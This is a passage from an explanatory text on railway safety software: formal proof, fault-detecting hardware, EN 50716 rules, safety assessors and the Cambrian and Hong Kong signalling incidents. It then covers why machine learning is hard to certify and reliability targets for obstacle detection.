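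Tools do most of the proofs automatically, but specialists have to guide the rest. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* describes a project with 23,000 proof obligations, of which tools proved 83% automatically, leaving about 3,900 for people. For the automatic shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris, which has 158,000 lines of Ada, Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language* (2021) reports 43,600 proofs, of which engineers worked through only 1,400 (about 3%) interactively. *Scalability of Formal Methods* (Mentre, 2014) gives a range of 3.3% to 8.1% for manual proofs and reports that the engineers finished all of them.

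The method has spread beyond line 14. Siemens adapted that line's product for many other metros, including line 4 in Paris. Leuschel reports that around 100 metro lines use an Alstom train control system whose developers generate code with B.

Application data complicates these proofs. On line 14, engineers kept the track data and the program in a single B project, according to *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (2012). Later projects separated them so that the data could change without recompilation. But the proof of the program then depends on assumptions about the track, which engineers must check for each installation. On the San Juan metro, the usual proof tool ran out of memory on about 80 of these assumptions. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues describe using another tool, ProB, to check them in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*.

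### Catching hardware faults while the program runs

A correct program can still produce a wrong output if the processor running it fails. Signalling engineers therefore build computers that deliver either a correct result or none, a property CENELEC calls self-checking.

One way to do this is two-out-of-three voting. Three computers receive the same inputs and run the same calculation, and the system acts only on a result that at least two of them share. If one computer disagrees, the system shuts it out and continues with the other two. If those two then disagree with each other, the system goes to its safe state.

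Compared with a simple pair, the third computer mainly keeps trains running. Suppose each computer fails once in 10,000 hours, so that λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour. A pair that must agree stops whenever either computer fails, which happens at a rate of 2λ, or about once every seven months. A set of three stops only if a second computer fails before staff repair the first. Three computers form three pairs, and the earlier formula gives 2λ²T for each pair, so the total is

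rate of stopping ≈ 6λ²T

With a repair time T of ten hours, this comes to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in about 190 years.

For safety, the relevant time is the interval between comparisons. If the computers compare results every second, two of them will fail within the same interval about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ times per hour, and the vote will be wrong only if both also produce the same wrong answer. This figure assumes that a fault shows up at the next comparison. A fault in a rarely used part of the memory may stay hidden for much longer, so the computers also need to test themselves regularly.

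French metro engineers developed an alternative, the coded processor, which can detect faults with a single computer. It stores each number x as A × x + B, where A is a fixed prime number and B is a signature specific to that variable. If A is 97 (real systems use a far larger prime), the number 5 with signature 11 becomes 496, and 7 with signature 23 becomes 702. Their sum is 1,198. Dividing by 97 gives 12, the correct answer, and a remainder of 34, the sum of the two signatures.

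Engineers can calculate that remainder before the program runs, and a separate checking circuit allows the output only if the remainder matches. A flipped bit changes the remainder, and so does fetching the wrong variable, since its signature differs. About one in 97 random errors would go undetected with this small code, but only about one in four billion would with a prime near 2³².

As with the paired computers described earlier, neither technique detects a mistake in the program itself. If the programmer wrote the wrong instruction, a coded processor will carry it out and still produce a valid remainder.

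### Changing software that is already in service

Before starting work on any change, the supplier must classify it as major or minor and justify the decision to the validator. At SIL 1 and above, the assessor also evaluates the decision. A major change to an existing system must comply with all of EN 50716, while a minor one must comply only with its maintenance rules.

Even minor changes need re-verification. Engineers analyse which parts of the system a change could affect, return to the appropriate stage of the life cycle and repeat all the later stages. If they improve the loop that implements R1, for example, they revise the component design, then the code, the tests and the trace links. Depending on the analysis, they re-verify only the changed component, every affected component or the complete system. Several small changes together may require a complete retest. The supplier must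 also be able to return to the previous release.

These rules are deliberately slow, which is a problem when a security flaw needs a quick repair. CENELEC acknowledges that railways may have to balance quick repairs against these rules, but still expects full testing, validation and approval before any update to safety-related software.

The same approach applies to software that predates EN 50716. The deadline for withdrawing the standard's two predecessors, EN 50128 and EN 50657, was 30 October 2026. Slovakia, for example, announced in its early 2024 edition of the CENELEC standard that its national versions of both would lapse that day.

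The new standard keeps much of the old process for SIL 4. According to LDRA, it also keeps the old chapter numbering, but it drops the separate integrator role and no longer requires an assessor for basic integrity software. CENELEC also added guidance on iterative development and modelling.

EN 50716 is not retrospective, so suppliers do not have to redevelop their older products. It also allows new projects to treat software developed under any version of the two older standards as compliant. An interlocking program written to EN 50128 can therefore stay in service and be installed at new stations until a major modification brings it under EN 50716.

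## What does an independent safety assessor check?

An independent safety assessor checks whether the developers followed the prescribed process and whether the result is fit for its purpose. Most of the work is reading the developers' documents, with some audits and visits to tests. Investigators have examined two cases, in Wales and Hong Kong, in which a dangerous software fault got past this check. In both, the assessor had noticed that the evidence was weak, but trains ran anyway.

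### Who must be independent of whom

The rules on who may check whose work tighten at SIL 1 and again at SIL 3, as the table shows.

| Software level | Rules that start at this level |
|---|---|
| Basic integrity | Verifiers and validators may not write the requirements, design or code. A validator may not report to the people who do, or supervise them, and may not be the project manager or configuration manager. |
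| SIL 1 | The project needs an assessor. Nobody may test a component for which they wrote the requirements, design or code. If a verifier or validator runs tests, a colleague must review them. |
| SIL 3 | The validator may not report to the project manager. If a validator also does verification, another validator must review it. |

A small team can still comply. Two programmers may test each other's components, and one person may be both verifier and validator, though SIL 3 and SIL 4 require the extra review.

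CENELEC requires the assessor to be more independent than anyone else on the project, but still lets either the supplier or the customer appoint the assessor, even from its own staff. The assessor must belong to a different part of the organisation from everyone with another role in the project.

The assessor may see every project document. For the movement authority software described earlier, the assessor would check that the team chose suitable techniques for SIL 4 and applied them properly to all the software that needed them. The assessor also examines how the team controls changes, and compares the staff's skills with the competencies that Annex B of EN 50716 lists for each role. The assessor must agree to the contents of the validation plan, and may watch tests and ask for more. In the final report, the assessor lists every departure from the standard and judges how much each one matters.

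The validator, not the assessor, has the power to release the software. An assessor who finds serious faults can write an unfavourable report, but someone else has to act on it.

If another assessor has already reported on the software, the new assessor need only check that the software suits its new use and surroundings and that the earlier report confirmed a high enough SIL. This saves a lot of effort when a supplier sells one product to many railways, but an oversight in the first assessment can carry over into later ones.

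### Four bodies that examine a new system

European railways use several kinds of outside examiner, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Body | What it examines | What it issues | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety assessor | The system's software and safety case | An assessment report | A favourable conclusion |
| Assessment body | How the proposer managed the risks of a significant change, and the results | A safety assessment report | A favourable conclusion |
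| Notified body | Compliance with the EU's technical specifications for interoperability | A certificate | The certificate |
| National safety authority | The application to put the system into service | An authorisation | The authorisation |

The European Commission's regulation on risk assessment sets out the role of the assessment body. The body studies the proposer's documents, then judges the safety and quality processes and how the project applied them. The proposer then reads the body's report and decides whether to accept the change as safe.

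One organisation may hold more than one of these roles, and the regulation requires the examiners to avoid repeating each other's work. In certain cases, the proposer can choose the national authority as its assessment body, provided the authority offers the service and can show that it is independent of the authority's other functions.

### What goes into a safety case

The assessor of a signalling system works mainly from its safety case. EN 50129 divides this document into six parts:

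1. A definition of the system, including the exact version.
2. A quality management report, on how the supplier controlled its work.
3. A safety management report, on how it found hazards and set safety requirements.
4. A technical safety report, on why the design is safe, including when components fail.
5. References to the safety cases of any products inside the system.
6. A conclusion.

The fifth part lets suppliers base one safety case on others. A generic product case covers a reusable item, such as a radio block centre. A generic application case covers a set of products for one type of use, such as ETCS Level 2 on a rural line. A specific application case covers one installation, with separate parts for its design and its physical construction.

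Each safety case is valid only under stated conditions, called safety-related application conditions. For instance, a product case might be valid only if staff check certain data after every restart. The engineers who write the next case up must then show that the railway has a procedure for this check, or pass the condition on to whoever will operate the system. If a condition is lost between two cases, each may look sound by itself while the complete system is unsafe.

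### The Cambrian line, 2017

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), traces one safety claim through documents of this kind. The line, in Wales, has used ETCS Level 2 since 2011 as a pilot for the rest of Britain. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions in a subsystem called GEST, which sends them to the radio block centre for transmission to trains. In October 2017 seven restrictions were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

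The radio block centre restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, as a safe response to situations its programmers had not foreseen. Each restart erased the speed restrictions from its memory, and the GEST system had to send them again. The signalling had to enforce speed limits to SIL 4, but the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had built GEST only to SIL 2. To compensate for the lower level, Ansaldo relied on signallers, who compared the restrictions on their screen with a printed list before releasing any trains.

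The check could catch a failed upload only if the screen got its data independently of the upload. But a single part of the GEST program, the Operation thread, handled both. This thread failed, probably because the database was corrupted. RAIB could not confirm this because staff had deleted the database while restoring the service and the system had overwritten its logs.

The radio block centre restarted at about 23:10 on 19 October. GEST sent it no speed restrictions, but the screen still showed the old data, with all seven restrictions marked as active. The signallers saw nothing wrong and released the trains. Next morning three trains crossed the affected line before the driver of a fourth reported a fault. That train had just passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt.

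Ansaldo STS had identified this hazard years earlier. The table follows its claim that the screen would show the right restrictions.

| Stage | What the supplier had on record | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | GEST might fail to apply or display the correct restrictions | Any mention that one thread did both jobs |
| Safety requirement | The screen must always agree with GEST's server and with the radio block centre | A demand for separate data paths |
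| Validation | "Test 27", on the signallers' display | A test showing that the screen would stay correct, or warn signallers, if the software failed |
| Failure analysis | Nothing that it could produce for RAIB | An analysis of what would happen if the thread stopped |

The traceability records were complete, so someone checking only those would have found a requirement with a matching test. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and a team in Spain wrote the program. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably never knew that the two data paths had to be separate.

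The assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. GEST had no product safety case. Instead, Ansaldo STS had used a generic application case to justify it as a modification of the version for a French high-speed line. Lloyd's Register Rail raised an observation in its most serious category, because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo STS replied that the French railway SNCF had not asked for a product safety case, and sent SNCF's review of the whole French system. SNCF had raised five points about GEST, and the French project had closed all of them. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this and closed its observation.

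However, engineers later changed the French design to store the speed restrictions in memory that survives a restart, so that track maintenance staff would not have to confirm them after every restart. This happened to remove the hazard in France. Ansaldo STS saw no need to do the same in Wales because it trusted the signallers' check. Neither the assessor nor Network Rail, which owns the line, knew of the French change.

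The other examiners did not fill the gap. The notified body did not have to look closely at GEST, which was outside the European specification. Network Rail reviewed the requirements, but RAIB thought it probably lacked the experience to do so rigorously enough.

RAIB believes that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the flaw. Hitachi STS, which had absorbed Ansaldo STS, objected that nobody could write one for GEST because it ran on commercial hardware and software. This explains why there was no safety case, but the supplier still needed to analyse the failure somewhere, and RAIB found that the documents offered instead did not.

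RAIB recommended that Network Rail adopt a mandatory procedure for its role as a buyer of safety software. RAIB also asked Hitachi STS to review its safety processes and provide a technical fix that met SIL 4. It made two further recommendations, on keeping data after failures and sharing lessons from them. It also reminded assessors to find out how thorough another body's review was before relying on it.

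The work took more than four years, and the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) reported progress to RAIB in letters titled *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*. ORR (2020) listed the supplier's review as implemented, and ORR (2021) did the same for the procedure on keeping data. The action on Network Rail's new procedure was closed by March 2023 (Stewart, 2023), and the action on the technical fix was closed by March 2024 (Stewart, 2024).

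### Central station, Hong Kong, 2019

Lloyd's Register Rail raised a doubt and then dropped it, but the assessor in Hong Kong persisted. MTR Corporation, the city's metro operator, was replacing the signalling on its Tsuen Wan line. In the new system, computers called zone controllers keep a safe distance between moving trains, so the line no longer needs fixed blocks. This account follows the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) by the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), which regulates railway safety in Hong Kong.

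Such systems usually have two zone controllers for each area. One is in charge, and the other holds the same data and can take over at once. MTR wanted the line to keep running even if both failed, so the contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, added a third. The designers withheld six kinds of data from the third controller, because an exact copy might have made it fail in the same way as the others. One was the list of conflict zones, places such as crossovers that only one train may enter at a time. On taking over, the third controller had to rebuild this list from its stored data and fresh trackside information.

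In July 2017 a programmer made a mistake when changing the software, and the routine for rebuilding the conflict zones never ran. The design documents listed some of the data that the third controller would not receive but left out the conflict zones, so the people who later checked the software had no written requirement to check this function against. Nobody had fully tested conflicting routes with both main controllers out of action, either in the factory or on the line.

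MTR created that situation in a night-time drill on 18 March 2019, with 34 trains and no passengers. The third controller was a precaution against common-cause failure, but it allowed a systematic failure. When it took over, it held no conflict zone for the crossover at Central station, so it let one train leave the station at 31 km/h while another arrived at 19 km/h, and they collided on the crossover. One driver pressed the emergency stop button too late to prevent the collision. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

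MTR's assessor, the consultancy Arthur D. Little, had warned five months earlier that weaknesses in the safety assurance could lead to an unsafe incident. It wrote again on 6 February and 5 March 2019. By then it did not believe that the system fully met international standards or that the contractor's development process suited such complex software. The contractor had kept finding possible safety defects in the core software after certifying it, and the assessor considered the chance of an unsafe incident unacceptably high.

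In response to these warnings, the contractor carried out extra checks, which did not find the mistake, and MTR postponed the opening by six months. But the drills continued. The assessor's contract covered safety before the line carried passengers, but not whether the system was ready for testing with trains. TPD System Asia, a consultancy that EMSD hired, found that people had misread a PowerPoint presentation as permission to hold the drills. It also found that MTR had not shared the assessor's latest findings with EMSD.

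EMSD's experts were cautious about how much the warnings could have achieved. Roderick Smith of Imperial College pointed out that nobody had clearly told MTR to stop testing, and that eight earlier drills had gone smoothly. An independent audit of the software was due in February 2019 but ran late. EMSD thought the audit might have found the mistake, while its consultants thought it might not have.

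A simulation would have been more likely to reveal the fault. After the accident, investigators ran the same software through the same scenario on simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto, and the two trains collided in the simulations too. The assessor could not identify the faulty routine, but its doubts about the whole process were a good reason to simulate the scenario before sending out 34 trains.

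MTR blamed Thales for three errors in the 2017 software change, as Tsang reported in *MTR Corp blames Thales for crash that closed section of Tsuen Wan*. EMSD agreed that a programming error caused the collision, but told MTR not to rely too much on its contractor. It also noted that MTR's inquiry had not covered how well MTR's project team supervised the work.

MTR promised to extend the assessor's remit to tests with trains, improve its simulator, and set up a committee with the contractor to oversee testing and consider the assessor's advice. MTR had suspended train tests straight after the collision, and the government would allow them to resume only once EMSD had confirmed that the system was safe. MTR had first planned to open the new signalling in May 2018. By November 2022 it expected to open it in 2025 at the earliest, according to RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may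 come in 2025* (2022).

### Can assessors judge the companies that pay them?

One objection to this regime is that assessors depend on the companies they assess. The client chooses and pays the assessor and supplies most of the documents. An assessor that often delays projects may not win the next contract. EU law allows much of this arrangement. Unless other legislation already names an assessment body, the proposer appoints its own, which may be part of the same company.

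The main safeguard is outside supervision of the assessors. Under the European Commission's regulation, an assessment body must be accredited or officially recognised, unless the national safety authority does the work itself. The criteria for approval include competence, independence and impartiality. If no other country needs to recognise the assessment, the national authority may agree to relax some of the other criteria. Recognition usually lasts at most five years. The supervising body checks the assessor periodically and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its approval, so an assessor that is too lenient risks losing its whole business.

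Accreditation has changed some assessors' methods. Ricardo, the successor to Lloyd's Register Rail, told RAIB that it had revised its procedures to become accredited. Its assessors now check more systematically that the project has recorded its safety assumptions and has evidence for every safety requirement linked to a hazard. Such a check might well have led to questions about Test 27 on the Cambrian line.

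Neither case shows an assessor keeping quiet to please a client, though two cases cannot settle how much payment influences assessors. Lloyd's Register Rail gave its observation the most serious grade, and Arthur D. Little repeated an unwelcome message to the company that had hired it. The clients' influence is easier to see in what they asked the assessors to examine. Network Rail did not ask its assessor for a critical review of GEST's requirements, and MTR left readiness for testing out of the contract. EU law limits this problem by fixing the assessment body's tasks. But the proposer still decides whether a change is significant, and if it decides the change is not, it need only keep a record of its reasons.

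Reliance on the supplier's documents is harder to fix. Assessors may audit the work and watch tests, but they cannot rebuild a whole system to see how it behaves. RAIB's investigation needed almost a full rebuild, because so little of GEST's original design record survived that Hitachi STS had to reverse-engineer the software and build a replica of the control centre's system to find out how it had failed.

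The national authority is supposed to be the final check, because it does not depend on the project for income and can refuse permission, but it can act only on what it knows. EMSD could have stopped the drills in Hong Kong, and the assessor's warnings would have given it a reason to consider doing so if it had received them. The MTR commitments that EMSD lists widen the assessor's remit but do not require anyone to send the assessor's findings to EMSD.

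## Why does machine learning not fit the railway software standard?

EN 50716 depends on people reading requirements, designs and code, and checking that each agrees with the one before. The code of a neural network is short and easy to read, but its behaviour depends on parameters, often millions of them, that nobody can check in this way. CENELEC therefore grades machine learning as not recommended at every SIL. A team may still use machine learning if it records its reasons, but those reasons must address problems that CENELEC considers unsolved.

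### How the entry changed

The 2011 edition of EN 50128 mentioned artificial intelligence only briefly, for forecasting faults, correcting them and planning maintenance, according to *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), a paper by engineers from SNCF, Thales and other companies. The mention applied only to SIL 0, and Delseny and colleagues confirm that the standard did not recommend AI at higher levels.

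IEC 61508, which Europe adopts as EN 61508, has a similar entry. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the standard's table of techniques is neutral about AI for fault correction at SIL 1, while another part describes AI as a very efficient way to correct faults. From SIL 2 upwards, AI is not recommended in the table. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists the reasons, including the difficulty of keeping such software understandable, predictable and testable.

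The drafters probably had a different kind of AI in mind. The description in IEC 61508, reproduced in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020), assumes rules that engineers can derive from the specification and check against it. That fits a hand-written expert system much better than a network trained on images. Braband and Schäbe also take the objection to apply only to a control system that uses AI to rearrange itself after a fault, which would make it unpredictable. AI that performs the control function itself is not a reaction to a fault, so on this reading the old entry did not cover an obstacle detector.

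CENELEC closed off that argument in 2023 by widening the entry.

| Standard | Entry | Below SIL 1 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 to SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | AI for fault correction | No such level | No recommendation | Not recommended |
| EN 50128 (2011) | AI for fault correction | Not discouraged | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| EN 50716 (2023) | Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

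### Why the exception is hard to use

None of the approved combinations of techniques for software architecture includes machine learning, so an assessor does not have to accept it. If a team can justify another combination, CENELEC states only that the assessor "may find this acceptable". Thomas and Conrad point out that EN 50716 gives no guidance on the conditions under which a railway could use AI, so a supplier has little basis for judging what justification would be enough.

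Even with a good justification, the standard's other rules would still apply, including those on readable code, modular structure, test coverage and traceability. A neural network's code can technically satisfy several of these rules because it consists mostly of repeated arithmetic, but the rules do not cover the parameters that determine the network's behaviour.

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that choosing measures from a table according to SIL can hardly work for machine learning. They propose that developers select measures for each system and argue, in a document much like a safety case, that these are sufficient. This would make the exception in EN 50716 the normal procedure.

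*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a simpler reason why railways do not use AI at higher SILs: models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, which falls short of the tolerable hazard rates. Comparing the two requires a conversion, because accuracy is a share of images and a hazard rate is a number per hour. The grade in EN 50716 also does not depend on accuracy, so a detector that never made a mistake would still be "not recommended".

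CENELEC explains its objection in an annex. It names four challenges that nobody can yet be confident of solving, even with techniques now under development: obtaining complete and accurate training data, verifying the trained software, validating a function that the software only approximates, and coping with adversarial inputs and missing causality.

### When is a training set complete?

Picard and colleagues studied a camera system that reads lineside signals, a job that drivers do today. The network receives one colour image with a box around the signal and returns the signal's state. The task is simple, but weather and lines vary, and a signal may be damaged or partly hidden.

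Engineers can easily tell whether an interlocking's application data is complete, because the criterion is something like "all the signals in this area". A camera can produce a practically unlimited number of different images, so for training data Picard and colleagues replace strict completeness with representativeness, which means that the dataset's key features have the same distribution as in real operation.

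That criterion works badly for rare events. Suppose snow half covers a signal lamp in one image out of every ten million. A representative set of a million images has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. Engineers can add images of snowy signals on purpose, but this makes the set less representative, and they can add only the cases they think of.

How engineers divide the data also matters, because neighbouring video frames are almost identical. If one goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the network has in effect already seen the test image, and its result will look better than it should. Picard and colleagues warn that this happens easily and want a machine learning expert to guard against it, alongside one expert on the railway application and another on the cameras.

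### A small network that passes its tests

A toy obstacle detector shows why code coverage tells engineers so little about a network. It has two inputs between 0 and 1: x₁, the brightness of a patch between the rails, and x₂, the brightness of the ballast around it. An obstacle may be lighter or darker than the ballast, so the train should brake whenever the two differ by more than 0.3. The trained network calculates:

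h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

score = 1.0 × h₁ + 0.1 × h₂

The train brakes if the score exceeds 0.3. The unit h₁ responds to light obstacles and h₂ to dark ones. The weight of 0.1 should have been 1.0, but the training set contained too few dark obstacles.

| Image | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light obstacle | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | Brake | Yes |
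| Clear track in slight shade | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Clear | Yes |
| Dark obstacle | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.07 | Clear | No |

The program is a loop that subtracts, replaces negative results with zero, adds up the weighted results and compares the total with 0.3. The image of the light obstacle produces one positive and one negative difference, so it covers both outcomes of the check for negative numbers. It leaves only the final "clear" outcome untested, and the image of the shaded track covers that. These two images therefore achieve full branch coverage and both give the right answer, yet the detector misses every dark obstacle.

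Covering every path through the code would not help, because the dark obstacle follows the same path as the shaded track. Checking that each unit has been active at least once would not help either, since the two test images already activate both units. The mistake is in a number, and these measures only count the lines, branches or units that the tests exercise.

Real networks behave the same way. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment by the developers of the testing tool DeepXplore in which one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code. Thomas and Conrad apply this coverage problem to railways, along with two others that Dmitriev and colleagues found in aviation.

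Traceability is one of them. In the toy network, an engineer can trace the requirement to detect dark obstacles to the weight of 0.1 and see that it is wrong. In a network with millions of weights, engineers cannot practically link a particular weight to a particular requirement. They also cannot trace weights back to requirements, so they cannot search for behaviour that no requirement specifies.

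The other problem is verification by review. A reviewer can read a design document and judge whether it is accurate and consistent, but cannot judge a list of weights this way. Tests on datasets can replace only part of this review.

Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to satisfy the aviation rules at Level D, the second lowest of five levels. They classify the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, and the objectives for such requirements do not apply at Level D. This is legitimate, but it works because the standard has fewer objectives at that level, and it does not make the network easier to understand. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) builds on their work and is also limited to Level D.

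### Could the weights count as application data?

A supplier might hope to certify the network's code once and treat the weights as application data, like the track layout that configures an interlocking.

Dmitriev and colleagues rejected the aviation equivalent because the aviation standard would require them to verify all the behaviour that results from the data. This is practical for a small table, but they think it is impossible for a large network. Picard and colleagues add that an interlocking's code limits what the system can do whatever data it uses, so engineers can prove some properties from the code alone. A network's code imposes hardly any such limits.

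The railway rules for data would be just as hard to meet. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, CENELEC highly recommends formal proof that application data is correct. Engineers can check an interlocking's data by comparing each entry with the track plan, but they have no similar reference for the correct value of a learned model's weight.

### Learning the wrong rule

According to CENELEC, the main advantage of machine learning is that it can generalise to cases nobody defined beforehand. This ability also makes validation difficult, because the validator has to establish that the network "has learned the correct function".

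Suppose most of the training images of people on the track show maintenance staff in orange clothing, because they are the easiest people for a railway to film there. A network could match nearly all the labels by detecting orange. If the test images come from the same source, it will also pass the tests, and then miss a child in a grey coat. A validator of conventional software could compare the program with a written rule. Here, as Picard and colleagues observe, the dataset may be the whole specification, so the network's mistake is also in the specification that the validator would check it against.

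The same example shows what CENELEC means by missing causality. People on the track often wear orange, but orange clothing is not what makes something a person. The network learns the correlation, which holds only while circumstances stay the same. If the railway changed its uniforms to yellow, the detector would perform worse even though the software had not changed.

Adversarial inputs exploit such correlations deliberately. Take a score that adds up a million pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. Suppose someone changes every pixel by one brightness step out of 255, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then moves by

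1,000,000 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 3.9

which could easily be enough to turn "person" into "clear", though no human would notice the difference. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.004. Ordinary camera noise is therefore a poor test of this weakness. Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but they also add up very many small contributions. For a railway, the worry is that someone could put a pattern on a signal or beside the track that makes the network misread it.

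### What engineers can still check

Much of a learned system remains conventional software. CENELEC treats building the model and writing the training algorithm as ordinary software engineering. If the function needs a SIL, this code has to meet the relevant rules of EN 50716. The same rules probably apply to the platform that runs the trained network on the train.

These rules would catch real mistakes in the training program. For instance, engineers often mirror their images to get more training examples. If the program mirrors the image but not the box that marks the obstacle, the network learns from wrong labels. An ordinary component test would find this fault. However, even a perfect training program will produce a bad detector from bad data. The program also resembles a T3 tool under CENELEC's definition, because its output ends up in the running software. Engineers can check a compiler's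 output against the source code, but they have no comparable check for trained weights.

For the network's own behaviour, Thomas and Conrad propose micro-ODDs, an idea they take from Schleiss and colleagues. Engineers split the operational design domain (ODD) into many narrowly defined situations, such as "an adult standing on straight track, 300 to 400 m ahead, at dusk in light rain", and write a requirement for each. They then confirm that the training data represents each situation properly and test the detector in that situation.

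This restores a level between the general requirement, "detect people on the track", and the network's weights. A reviewer can trace that requirement to the one for adults at dusk, and from there to particular images and test results. Thomas and Conrad would also use explainability methods, which estimate which parts of a network contribute to a result, to link each requirement to parts of the network.

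The drawback is the number of situations. Six attributes with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 micro-ODDs, and 100 labelled images for each would require about 1.6 million images. Ten attributes give almost 9.8 million micro-ODDs. Engineers will have to merge or leave out most combinations and justify the choice. The list will also omit any attribute that nobody thought of, such as the colour of people's clothing.

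### Progress since 2023

Research has made the most progress on the problem of training data. A team that uses micro-ODDs can show an assessor which situations its data covers and where the gaps are, but not that its list of situations is complete.

Thomas and Conrad say that tests for each micro-ODD would give an adequate measure of how well the requirements are covered, but they found no universally accepted way to measure coverage of the network's structure. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) also says that how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical use is an open question.

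If each micro-ODD has explicit requirements, the validator can check the detector against them, and explainability methods might reveal that a network is responding to orange clothing. For railways, this approach is so far more a proposal than an established method.

There has been less progress on adversarial inputs and missing causality than on the other two challenges. The safety argument of the research project safe.trAIn has five pillars. One is a sufficient understanding of what causes a system's behaviour, and another includes monitoring for inputs unlike the training data. This monitoring should help with unfamiliar scenes, but it may miss an adversarial image, which can be almost identical to a familiar one. CENELEC kept all four challenges in its 2026 draft amendment.

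Thomas and Conrad expect measures applied to the learned component itself to achieve roughly basic integrity, or possibly an initial level of safety integrity. They consider this too low for most safety-critical applications, which would need other components around the network to make up for its errors.

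## How reliable must automatic obstacle detection be?

Researchers have proposed targets for obstacle detection that range from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and one large project chose a 1% probability of failure on demand instead. Engineers have no earlier target to follow because watching the track has always been the driver's job, and attempts to measure how well drivers do it have produced very different results. A limit on failures per hour also depends on how often obstacles appear, and railways rarely record the ones that trains avoid.

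### What the detector has to do

Signalling already keeps trains apart, so an obstacle detector doesn't have to. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Germany's rail digitalisation programme, leaves that task to signalling in its AutomatedTrain project, which covers trains without passengers at up to 40 km/h under full ETCS supervision. The project also excludes level crossings, which a detector would have to handle on an ordinary line. In *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, a final report by the inspection company TÜV Rheinland on the safe.trAIn project, Röhrig and Walter (2025) found no established substitute for the driver on open regional lines.

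In *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022) attribute over 83% of significant accidents on European railways, and almost 1,000 deaths a year in the EU, to obstacles, including people on the track. Most of the dead are outside the train. Each year 250 to 300 people die at level crossings, and moving trains kill over 600 others, not counting suicides.

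Thomas and Conrad list three typical safety goals for a perception system:

- It recognises potentially dangerous objects in the train's clearance envelope, the space that must stay free for a train to pass.
- It recognises people who unintentionally enter that space or the suction area beside it, where the draught from a train can pull them in.
- It avoids unjustified emergency braking.

The last goal limits how cautious the detector can be. Rosić and colleagues warn that emergency braking can derail a train, and that a train without staff takes far longer to get moving again. A detector that checks the track once a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of a million will brake unnecessarily about once every 280 hours. If a dangerous obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours, there will be about 36 false alarms for every real obstacle.

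### Targets based on consequences

The most detailed targets come from ATO-RISK, a project of the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research. *Risk Analysis for Automatic Train Operation* (Braband, Kinas and colleagues, 2023) describes its method. For each function a driverless train needs, the analysts asked what accident could follow if the function failed, and assigned that accident to a severity class. They then considered what else might prevent the accident, and read a tolerable failure rate from a matrix in a German pre-standard. They used classes because Germany lacked the data to estimate all the probabilities directly. According to Thomas and Conrad, the resulting levels range from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases.

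The required reliability depends partly on whom the detector must protect. German law forbids the public to go onto the tracks, and the project treated that law as a code of practice that makes the risk to trespassers and people attempting suicide acceptable. The detector should still find them as well as it can, but the analysts set no target for detecting them. They did analyse the risk to playing children, people with disabilities, and anyone who slips down a bank onto the line.

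Excluding trespassers is legally tidy but hard to implement, because a camera cannot tell a trespasser from someone who fell onto the track. In practice the detector has to look for everyone. The exclusion mainly affects the calculation, because the count of dangerous obstacles then omits many of the people whom trains hit.

For trains entering a station slowly, Braband and colleagues adopted the rules for Nuremberg's driverless metro, which correspond to SIL 1. The test object is a ball 30 cm across, and the system may ignore anything smaller. Trains that pass a platform at high speed needed a separate analysis because metros have no comparable case.

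Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, use a second target, for driverless freight trains at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the detector reports a clear track when an obstacle is present, and they allow this at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour. They took the figure from work by Rangra and colleagues in 2018 and associate it with SIL 3, although a rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ is the lowest rate in the SIL 2 band of the EN 50129 table. They chose not to go lower because a freight train that hits an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. That is reasonable for a rock on the line, but a person on the track is in as much danger from a freight train as from a passenger train.

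### The driver as a reference system

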